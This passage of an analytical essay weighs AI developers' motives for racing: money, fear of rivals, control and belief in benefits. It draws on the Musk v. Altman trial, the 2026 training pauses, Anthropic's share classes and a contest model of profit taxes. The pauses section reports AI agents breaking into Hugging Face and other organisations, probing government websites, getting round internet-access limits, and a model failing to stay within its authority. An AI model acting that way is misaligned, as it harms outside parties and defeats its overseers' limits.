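Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Brockman's wish to be a billionaire outweighed his wish to serve humanity. Brockman confirmed that he put no money into OpenAI and that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion. He also admitted that he never paid the $100,000 donation he mentioned in a 2015 email asking Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for money. When Molo asked why he had not given back the extra $29 billion, Brockman conceded that he had not. According to Sherwood News, he said he had asked Altman how to donate.

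Brockman testified that he meant a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He said he had faced a choice between giving Musk control of OpenAI and raising money as a for-profit without him. He also pointed out that the non-profit now holds a stake worth as much as $200 billion.

Brockman had no audience to impress, so the entry does well on the privacy test and is strong evidence that he wanted to be rich. The record also counts against him on cost, because he kept the stake and did not pay the donation. But the entry is weaker evidence that he wanted money more than anything else, since he also worried in it about being under one man's control. The two concerns led to the same choice. Under one proposal in those talks, Musk would have held a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. An 11% stake is worth $1 billion when the company is worth about $9 billion,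 so Brockman could become a billionaire only if OpenAI attracted the sort of money he thought it needed anyway.

Musk's lawyers relied more heavily on Brockman's entries about honesty from November 2017. After talking with Sutskever on 6 November, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight and thought that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, as saying that the January order confirmed substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

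OpenAI gives the opposite reading. It says Musk had demanded a formal commitment to the non-profit, and Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not make a commitment he might break. It also says that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms, and that Musk and his staff knew the two preferred a for-profit. The longer notes partly support this account. In them, Brockman ranked a B-corp with suitable control first, a well-funded non-profit second and quitting third. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", which reads as a reason against doing it.

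OpenAI's account has gaps. Brockman had already told Musk in September that he would like to continue with the non-profit, and he kept reassuring him until January. A few days after the November meeting, in a note headed "our plan", he wrote that making "the billions" would be nice. OpenAI left that line out of its reply. The longer notes also weaken the argument that the mission required billions. It may have needed them eventually, but Brockman, apparently drafting what to tell Musk, estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

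The journal is therefore good evidence that money was among at least one founder's reasons, and that he was uneasy about what Musk had been told. It cannot show how OpenAI's leaders as a group weighed money against the mission. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), written after two weeks of testimony, found no conclusive document on either side.

### The 2026 pauses in training and release

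OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. Stopping work slows a developer down in a race, so it could be good evidence that its leaders care about something besides winning.

OpenAI's first long pause came after its AI agents, programs that act on a computer by themselves, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the trial-and-error training, called reinforcement learning, that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

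The second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

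Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Safety explains all these decisions, but so do legal exposure and reputation. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and new regulation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, when the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several developers. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, since few businesses would run it on their own systems. Most of the pauses came after an incident that had harmed outsiders, when all these motives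 favored a pause.

The August pause was a small sacrifice for OpenAI, which stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept selling its existing products. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger one, because OpenAI gave up revenue from a new model while Anthropic was releasing new ones. It was also the least public of these decisions, since the news came out through a newspaper report, and that makes it better evidence of motive. A developer determined to stay ahead no matter what would have released the model. But the decision fits concern for reputation about as well as concern for safety.

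The change test points the other way for Anthropic. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One would expect this change from a company that feared a less careful developer getting ahead, but also from one that feared losing customers.

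In June the Trump administration told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, only days after releasing them, according to Sherwood News. This was Anthropic's most visible stop, and it must have cost the company sales. A careful use of the cost test would not count it as a sacrifice for safety, because officials had ordered most of it and Anthropic played down the flaw that worried them. Anthropic may have cut off Americans too only because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

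A pause that a developer began before any incident and continued while competitors released better models would be stronger evidence, because legal exposure and reputation would explain it much less well.

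## Fear that a worse rival will build it first

Before they set out to build advanced AI, several founders of frontier developers warned that it could be catastrophic. They give much the same four-step argument for building it anyway.

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over what happens next.
3. We would build it more carefully, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise get there first.
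4. So we should be at the front.

The argument for building AI before a worse rival does depends mostly on the claim to be better than the rivals. Someone who accepts that AI is coming and that it matters who builds it first could still campaign for a treaty or work on defences against AI. Starting another AI company looks like the answer only to people who believe they have better judgment or would take more care than their rivals. Founders are badly placed to assess that belief, because they are judging themselves and their competitors. Several developers started out convinced that they would be the most careful, though at most one of them can be.

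The claim that somebody will build AI anyway has a different weakness, because acting on it helps make it true. Each new developer trains researchers, shows investors what is possible and gives the next founder one more competitor to cite as a reason to build.

In the contest model described earlier, two equal developers with an effective prize of 100 spend 25 each. If a third equal developer joins, each spends only about 22, but their total spending rises from 50 to 67, so the race as a whole speeds up. If the companies also fear each other more after the third joins, the effective prize rises. An increase of an eighth brings each company's spending back to 25, and a larger increase raises it above that.

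### Google as the feared rival

Emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit show an early form of the argument. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world and staff earning start-up-like pay if it worked.

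Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. Musk gave his own explanation in a 2023 television interview, saying OpenAI existed because of late-night talks with his friend Larry Page, who Musk thought was not taking AI safety seriously enough.

Altman's email is weaker evidence than it looks. It was private, but he was asking a very rich man who worried about AI to back a project, so he had a reason to present the project as protection against Google.

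Musk's messages are better evidence because he was the one paying. On 19 February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. He also wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be a sensible rule for one company, but if every developer follows it, they will all think the race is closer than it is and hurry.

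Two days later Brockman asked how much OpenAI should offer new researchers. It was offering a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, and Google and Facebook were paying some people far more. Musk told him to go higher. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news". He said OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" if it did not get the best people.

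In this exchange, fear of a rival led directly to higher spending at a charity that had nothing to sell. Much the same had happened in December 2015, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers large counter-offers, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after it launched. Musk's complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" suggests that he feared its power at least as much as its carelessness.

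Fear also changed how the founders wanted to run OpenAI. In January 2016 somebody warned Musk that publishing all its research could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use the published work to build something unsafe. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed turning the non-profit into a for-profit company in 2018 and later into a government project. Fear of rivals thus gave a founder a reason to look for investors.

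### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Others in turn came to think OpenAI too careless to trust. In 2021 seven of its former staff founded Anthropic. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. They also believed that a company could lead on safety only by building advanced models itself. Anthropic similarly tells investors in its 2026 prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

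Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it. He reasons that a careful company could therefore reduce the danger from everyone's models by publishing safety methods that others adopt and by attracting talent that others want. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

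Amodei's version of the argument differs from the four steps above. He denies that the aim is to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He says Anthropic has to be near the front but does not have to win. He admits, though, that the method works better for the leader and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He returns to the older argument to explain why Anthropic does not stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

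He published this account in November 2026, weeks after Anthropic filed to go public, so it does poorly on the privacy test. The founders' departure from OpenAI is somewhat better evidence, but ambitious people who wanted their own company would have left too. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a safety-minded leader and others as someone who wants to control AI and shut out competitors.

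According to OpenAI, Musk started xAI in March 2023. In the same month he signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He then promised, in the 2023 interview, a "third option" besides Google and OpenAI, an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people because it would find them interesting. Musk had helped found OpenAI as the safer alternative to Google, and eight years later he used much the same reasoning against OpenAI.

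Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with two co-founders. In their founding statement, they promised to increase capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They named no rival, so fear of a worse one is harder to establish as a motive here than at the other two companies. Their complaint seems to have been that products were a distraction.

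According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominated progress at the frontier by September 2026. Both began as safer alternatives to the leading developer at the time.

### Whether fearful developers slow down when rivals do

A developer that races because it fears its rivals should slow down if they do, or if it gets far enough ahead of them. Anthropic has come closest to writing this into its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the policy has made any pause in development depend on a significant lead over competitors.

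The new rule follows from this argument, because a careful developer that stops in a close race may only let a careless one win. Under the rule, Anthropic would be least likely to pause when the race was closest, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Seven months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. He proposed three steps:

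- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

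The other chief executives quickly agreed in general terms. Altman wrote that OpenAI also needed to "pace the frontier" and would admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Nadella also support a slowdown, though the executives disagree on how to do it.

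Their agreement is weak evidence of fear, because a joint slowdown would also suit companies that want only money. In the contest model, two equal developers that each spend 25 to win a prize of 100 can expect to gain 25 each. If both halve their spending, their chances stay the same and each can expect to gain 37.5. Smaller companies made a related objection. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, told WKAR that under a freeze whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

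Antitrust law makes it hard to find out whether the leaders would keep such a bargain. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Amodei therefore wants a legal waiver from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Four customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development.

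No antitrust law prevents a developer from slowing down alone. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, the company explained that the call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. The explanation is consistent with the essay, which said that pacing would not halt training. But it also puts the slowdown in the future, so Anthropic gave up nothing in September.

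OpenAI's decision at the end of September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra gave Anthropic a chance to ease off, but it was a poor test. OpenAI held the model back because it did poorly in safety tests, and it remained free to release a better-behaved one, so a competitor that feared OpenAI had little reason to think the race was over.

Slowing down alone could be expensive for Anthropic. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Since late 2025 it has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of how its business does. A company could therefore enter the race out of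 fear and later be unable to afford to slow down.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes from a close reading of the full filing that Anthropic will not limit its pace unilaterally, beyond admitting evaluators. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. That claim fits badly with Amodei's essays. In September he wrote that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent its full form. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic believes that only a rule binding everyone can stop recursive self-improvement, but a company racing mainly for money could say the same.

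A sharper test would be whether a developer was willing to let a careful rival win, as it would be if it feared only careless or malicious winners, but not if it wanted the money. OpenAI nearly promised this in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete for the same customers and researchers, and neither has offered to stand aside for the other.

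### The objection that the argument justifies any speed

However fast a developer works, it can usually find a rival it distrusts close behind, which gives it a reason to work faster. Mowshowitz makes a version of this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, both towards superintelligence and towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks the best available practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, by Amodei's account, a company could influence the others from second place.

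Taken strictly, the argument justifies hurrying only while the benefit of beating a worse rival exceeds the extra danger of hurrying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer can work slowly or quickly. Slow work gives it a 30% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Fast work raises those chances to 60% and 15%. If its rival wins, the chance of disaster is 30%.

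The overall chance of disaster is 22.5% if the developer works slowly and 21% if it works quickly, so it should hurry. But if a win by the rival carried only a 25% risk, both speeds would be equally dangerous, and below 25% the slow pace would be safer. Hurrying therefore makes sense only if the developer is more careful than its rival by a wide enough margin to make up for its own haste.

The rival's reaction can reverse the result. Suppose the rival also hurries, so that the careful developer's chance of winning falls back to 30% and the risk from a rival win rises to 40%. The overall chance of disaster is then 32.5%, much higher than if neither had hurried. A developer will hurry too often if it ignores this reaction or thinks its rivals are more reckless than they are.

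Amodei answers that the danger is not fixed, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. He adds that if Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a real limit, but Anthropic would decide when it had reached it, while investors and customers were waiting for the next model. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the short term, but says it doesn't always do so.

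Some people at Anthropic put more emphasis on holding back. Joe Carlsmith, who works there but writes for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) that safe development requires progress on safety, good evaluation of risk and the ability to restrain development when safety demands it. A developer that is more careful than its rivals can provide some of the first two, but restraint is much harder to achieve alone, for the reasons Anthropic gives in its own policy.

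### What a profit tax does to a fearful developer

A profit tax has little direct effect on a developer that races out of fear, because part of what the developer hopes to gain is the prevention of harm, which is not taxed. The tax may still affect the developer indirectly by slowing the rival it fears.

Suppose two developers each have an effective prize of 100 and spend 25. One wants only money, while the other races mainly out of fear, with money making up a third of its prize. Both can deduct a third of their costs. A 50% profit tax reduces the money-driven developer's effective prize to 60 and leaves the fearful one's at 100. In this model, a developer with effective prize R and a rival with effective prize S spends R²S/(R + S)². The tax therefore cuts the money-driven developer's spending from 25 to about 14, but the fearful one's only to about 23.

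The fearful developer barely slows because two effects nearly cancel out. It can now spend less and keep the same chance of winning, but each dollar it spends also raises that chance by more. It would slow further if it became less afraid of its rival winning. A rival with less reason to rush might take more care, and its win would then do less harm. If that reduced the fearful developer's effective prize to 80, it would spend just under 20.

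Slowing a rival that starts well ahead can even make the fearful developer spend more. Against a rival whose effective prize is 200, the fearful developer spends about 22. If a tax halves the rival's prize to 100, the fearful developer spends 25, because it now has a better chance of catching up. Their combined spending still falls.

The indirect effect works only if a profit tax slows the feared rival. OpenAI's founders feared Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, can deduct almost all its racing costs from its advertising profits, so an ordinary profit tax would not slow it. A tax on computing power would, and a windfall tax that did not allow the same deductions might.

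Congress cannot tax what DeepSeek earns in China, and several of the people setting the pace of American AI development say China is the competitor they worry about. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". If a US tax slowed some American developers and China seemed to be catching up, the other American developers might speed up.

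This fear may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones. They would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans in ways such as training on the output of American models or copying methods that American companies have already proved. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers will therefore have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on American developers' computing power to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

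That forecast is about limits on American developers in general. A profit tax would slow some developers more than others, and those racing mainly out of fear of China would be among those it slowed least.

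## The wish for control

People who fear that a worse rival will control AGI often conclude that they should control it themselves, as a means of keeping a company to its mission or preventing a dictatorship, for example. Others may simply want to be in charge for its own sake, because control brings status or influence over history.

Either wish can make a developer hurry. If whoever builds AGI first decides how the world uses it, coming second means living with somebody else's decisions. In the model described earlier, the harm a leader expects from a rival's control and the satisfaction he expects from his own are both part of the untaxed prize. The two wishes differ in what would persuade him to slow down. A leader who wants control as a means could relax if a careful rival built AGI first, or if some rule prevented anyone from having sole control, but one who wants control as an end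 would see either outcome as a defeat.

The best evidence of a leader's motive is whether he accepts limits on his own power, such as a date when it ends or a body that can overrule him. Someone who only wants to keep AGI out of bad hands loses little by agreeing to such limits, and will probably care more about what the company does than about his own title. But a leader who honestly believes that nobody else can be trusted would also refuse them, so refusing is weaker evidence than accepting.

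### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that he and Sutskever themselves proposed a division of shares in the September 2017 talks about a for-profit OpenAI. Musk would have received a bare majority, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each, and Altman, the staff and everyone else the remaining quarter or so.

In an email on 13 September, Musk wrote that the first investors, chiefly himself, would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", he wrote, because the board would grow to 12 people or perhaps 16. But adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a newcomer, and Musk's four could have kept their majority for as long as he liked.

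On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", written with Brockman. They told Musk that the planned structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiations had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. They said, for example, that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis would create at DeepMind, so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

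Musk wanted the title of a job he disliked, which is the best evidence in the email that he wanted control partly for its own sake. Another possible reason is that a company in a hurry may work better if everybody knows who settles arguments. The description also comes from people negotiating against him, though they were writing to Musk himself, who would have known if it was false.

They also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what somebody is trying to minimise. They did not see why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing up to Musk over control when they had not.

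They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because their shares seemed good enough. So for a time the hope of profit made two founders less careful about who would control AGI.

Musk replied the same day, threatening to stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the non-profit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "a fool" paying for their start-up. He added that his earlier terms were no longer on offer. According to an adviser who reported to Musk, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages childish at times, and wanted ten days away to decide how far he could trust them.

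If Musk wanted control only as a safeguard, he could have offered a firmer limit on his own power. He withdrew instead, perhaps out of wounded pride or because he thought his partners were using him as a donor. In February 2018 he argued that OpenAI could hope to rival Google only by attaching itself to Tesla. That may have been a sincere judgement about money, but the arrangement would again have put him in charge.

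Sutskever and Brockman also had a personal interest, because their warning about dictatorship served their own independence as well as the public. Brockman was worrying about that independence in his journal at around the same time.

### Altman's removal and return

Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019, but the non-profit's board kept the legal power to dismiss him. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Sutskever, who had asked in 2017 what was driving Altman, was one of the directors who removed him.

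*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and the employees who wanted to follow him, so the directors could not stop the staff from rebuilding the company elsewhere.

In 2017 Musk told his co-founders Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, writing that once a company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. In 2023 OpenAI's staff overcame the board's legal rights by threatening to leave, though they did so to keep a leader rather than to restrain one.

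An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led the board to remove Altman, although the episode is often described as a fight between safety and profit. Altman had told a Senate committee that May that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so getting his job back mattered to him for reasons other than the value of a stake. His return doesn't show whether he wanted the job for the mission or for the position.

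OpenAI has since strengthened the formal checks. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director, and its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, the chief executive or somebody he designates ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The directors of 2023 already had enough legal power to remove Altman, so stronger legal powers do not address the weakness that led to their defeat.

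### Founders' votes today

Founders elsewhere have secured control through special shares. The most complete recent example is Anthropic, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
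| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Each founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes. Selling new shares does not dilute the Class F share. Lichtenberg writes that it expires once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times reports that it expires about three years after the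 number falls below three.

The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October, and its trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

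The founders also have ways around the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it will run Anthropic only once enough founders leave. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School considers the Trust watered down and says a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of its appointments, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier limit on the Trust, that a supermajority of investors could terminate it.

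If Anthropic's founders and trustees came into conflict, its employees might decide the outcome, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could do so by voting.

The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their stake in the company. After the offering they hold about an eighth of Anthropic's shares, worth roughly $20 billion per founder at the offer price of $83. Their ordinary and Class F shares together give them about 61% of the votes on general matters. All of them have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. If they all do, they will be entitled to about 2.5% of the profits and still hold a majority of the votes. Amodei also has permanent authority to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

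The pledge suggests that the founders value control, or what they can do with it, more than most of their money. But it is only a pledge so far, and the remaining 20% would leave each of them with about $4 billion. The evidence is mixed on whether they want control for its own sake. They share it among seven people, let it expire and gave a trust the power to elect most of the board, all limits that someone who wanted power for its own sake would resist. But they also kept a way to overrule the trust, which matters most if the trustees decide that the founders have gone wrong.

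Zuckerberg and Musk have fewer such limits. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, and doesn't need a co-founder's agreement. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Such shares are common, so neither arrangement proves an unusual love of power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

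### Why a cash tax leaves votes alone

A profit tax takes cash from the company, which lowers each share's earnings and value but doesn't change its number of votes. Anthropic's Class F share earns nothing, so a profit tax of 90% would leave its holders with as much control as no tax.

A cash tax can indirectly reduce a founder's voting power if the company has only one class of share. Suppose he owns 65% of a company worth $100 billion, which raises $25 billion by selling new shares. The new investors get 20%, and he keeps 52%. If a tax on future profits had cut the company's value to $50 billion, the new investors would have got a third of the company for the same $25 billion, leaving him with 43%. A founder determined to keep his majority would raise less money and probably build more slowly. Special shares remove that restraint, so they matter to the race as well as to the balance of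 power inside a company.

A tax on founders' personal wealth can have a similar effect, because a founder whose wealth is in shares may have to sell some to pay it. Fortune reported in 2026 that Zuckerberg had told Meta's directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions, and that Meta responded with a new class of stock.

A levy paid in voting shares would reach control directly. The leading example is Senator Sanders's bill, which would give the Treasury half of each large AI company's equity. Its effect on control would depend on which shares the Treasury received. A founder who owns 14% of a company through shares with ten votes each, while everyone else's shares have one, has 62% of the votes. If the company doubled its shares by issuing one-vote shares to the Treasury, he would have 43%. At Anthropic, the same levy paid in Class A shares would leave the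 founders with their 50.1% of the votes, so to reduce their control Congress would have to override the company's charter or take some of the Class F shares.

The earlier model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the money prize is 60, the value of control is 40, and the Treasury takes half the shares and so bears half the racing costs.

- If the Treasury's shares have no votes, the founder keeps 30 of the money and all 40 of the control. He pays half the costs, so his effective prize is 70/0.5 = 140, the same as under a 50% profit tax with full deductions.
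- If the levy also halves the value of his control, the effective prize is 50/0.5 = 100, the same as with no levy.
- If it ends his control altogether, the effective prize is 30/0.5 = 60.

A levy that gave the Treasury no votes would therefore make this founder race harder, while one that removed his control would make him race less. The second result assumes that he still sets the budget, which is doubtful once he has lost his majority. The commission voting the Treasury's shares would then have a say in the pace, and its members might want to be cautious or to beat China.

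### A shield or the loss of a check

Anthropic says its structure protects its mission. It describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

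The argument is sound but incomplete. A founder with a majority of the votes can hold back a dangerous but profitable model, and shareholders cannot vote him out for it. But he can also spend more and move faster than they would like. Founder control gives the founder's motives more weight than the shareholders', so it slows the race only if he wants to slow down.

Voting control also does not free the founders from having to find the money to pay suppliers. Anthropic has $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

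Critics object that nobody outside can correct a founder who goes wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, shareholders could do "nothing" if Anthropic's managers failed. Shareholders also press for things other than profit. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted until August 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

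Anthropic's answer is the Trust, whose independence is hard to judge because the founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen no explicit requirement that decisions such as whether to release a powerful but dangerous model go to the board.

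## Belief in what advanced AI will bring

Some people want to build advanced AI mainly because they expect it to do enormous good. They would want it to exist even if they feared no rival and had no prospect of controlling it. This hope is an odd motive for a race. If a cancer cure does the same good whichever company's model finds it, the cure adds nothing to what a believer gains by winning.

A founder who expects advanced AI to cure a disease has a reason to care when the cure arrives, and may spend more than profit alone would justify to get it sooner. He will race against rivals only if he also thinks his own company would deliver the benefits sooner than they would, or share them better, as most founders seem to think.

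### Cures and plenty

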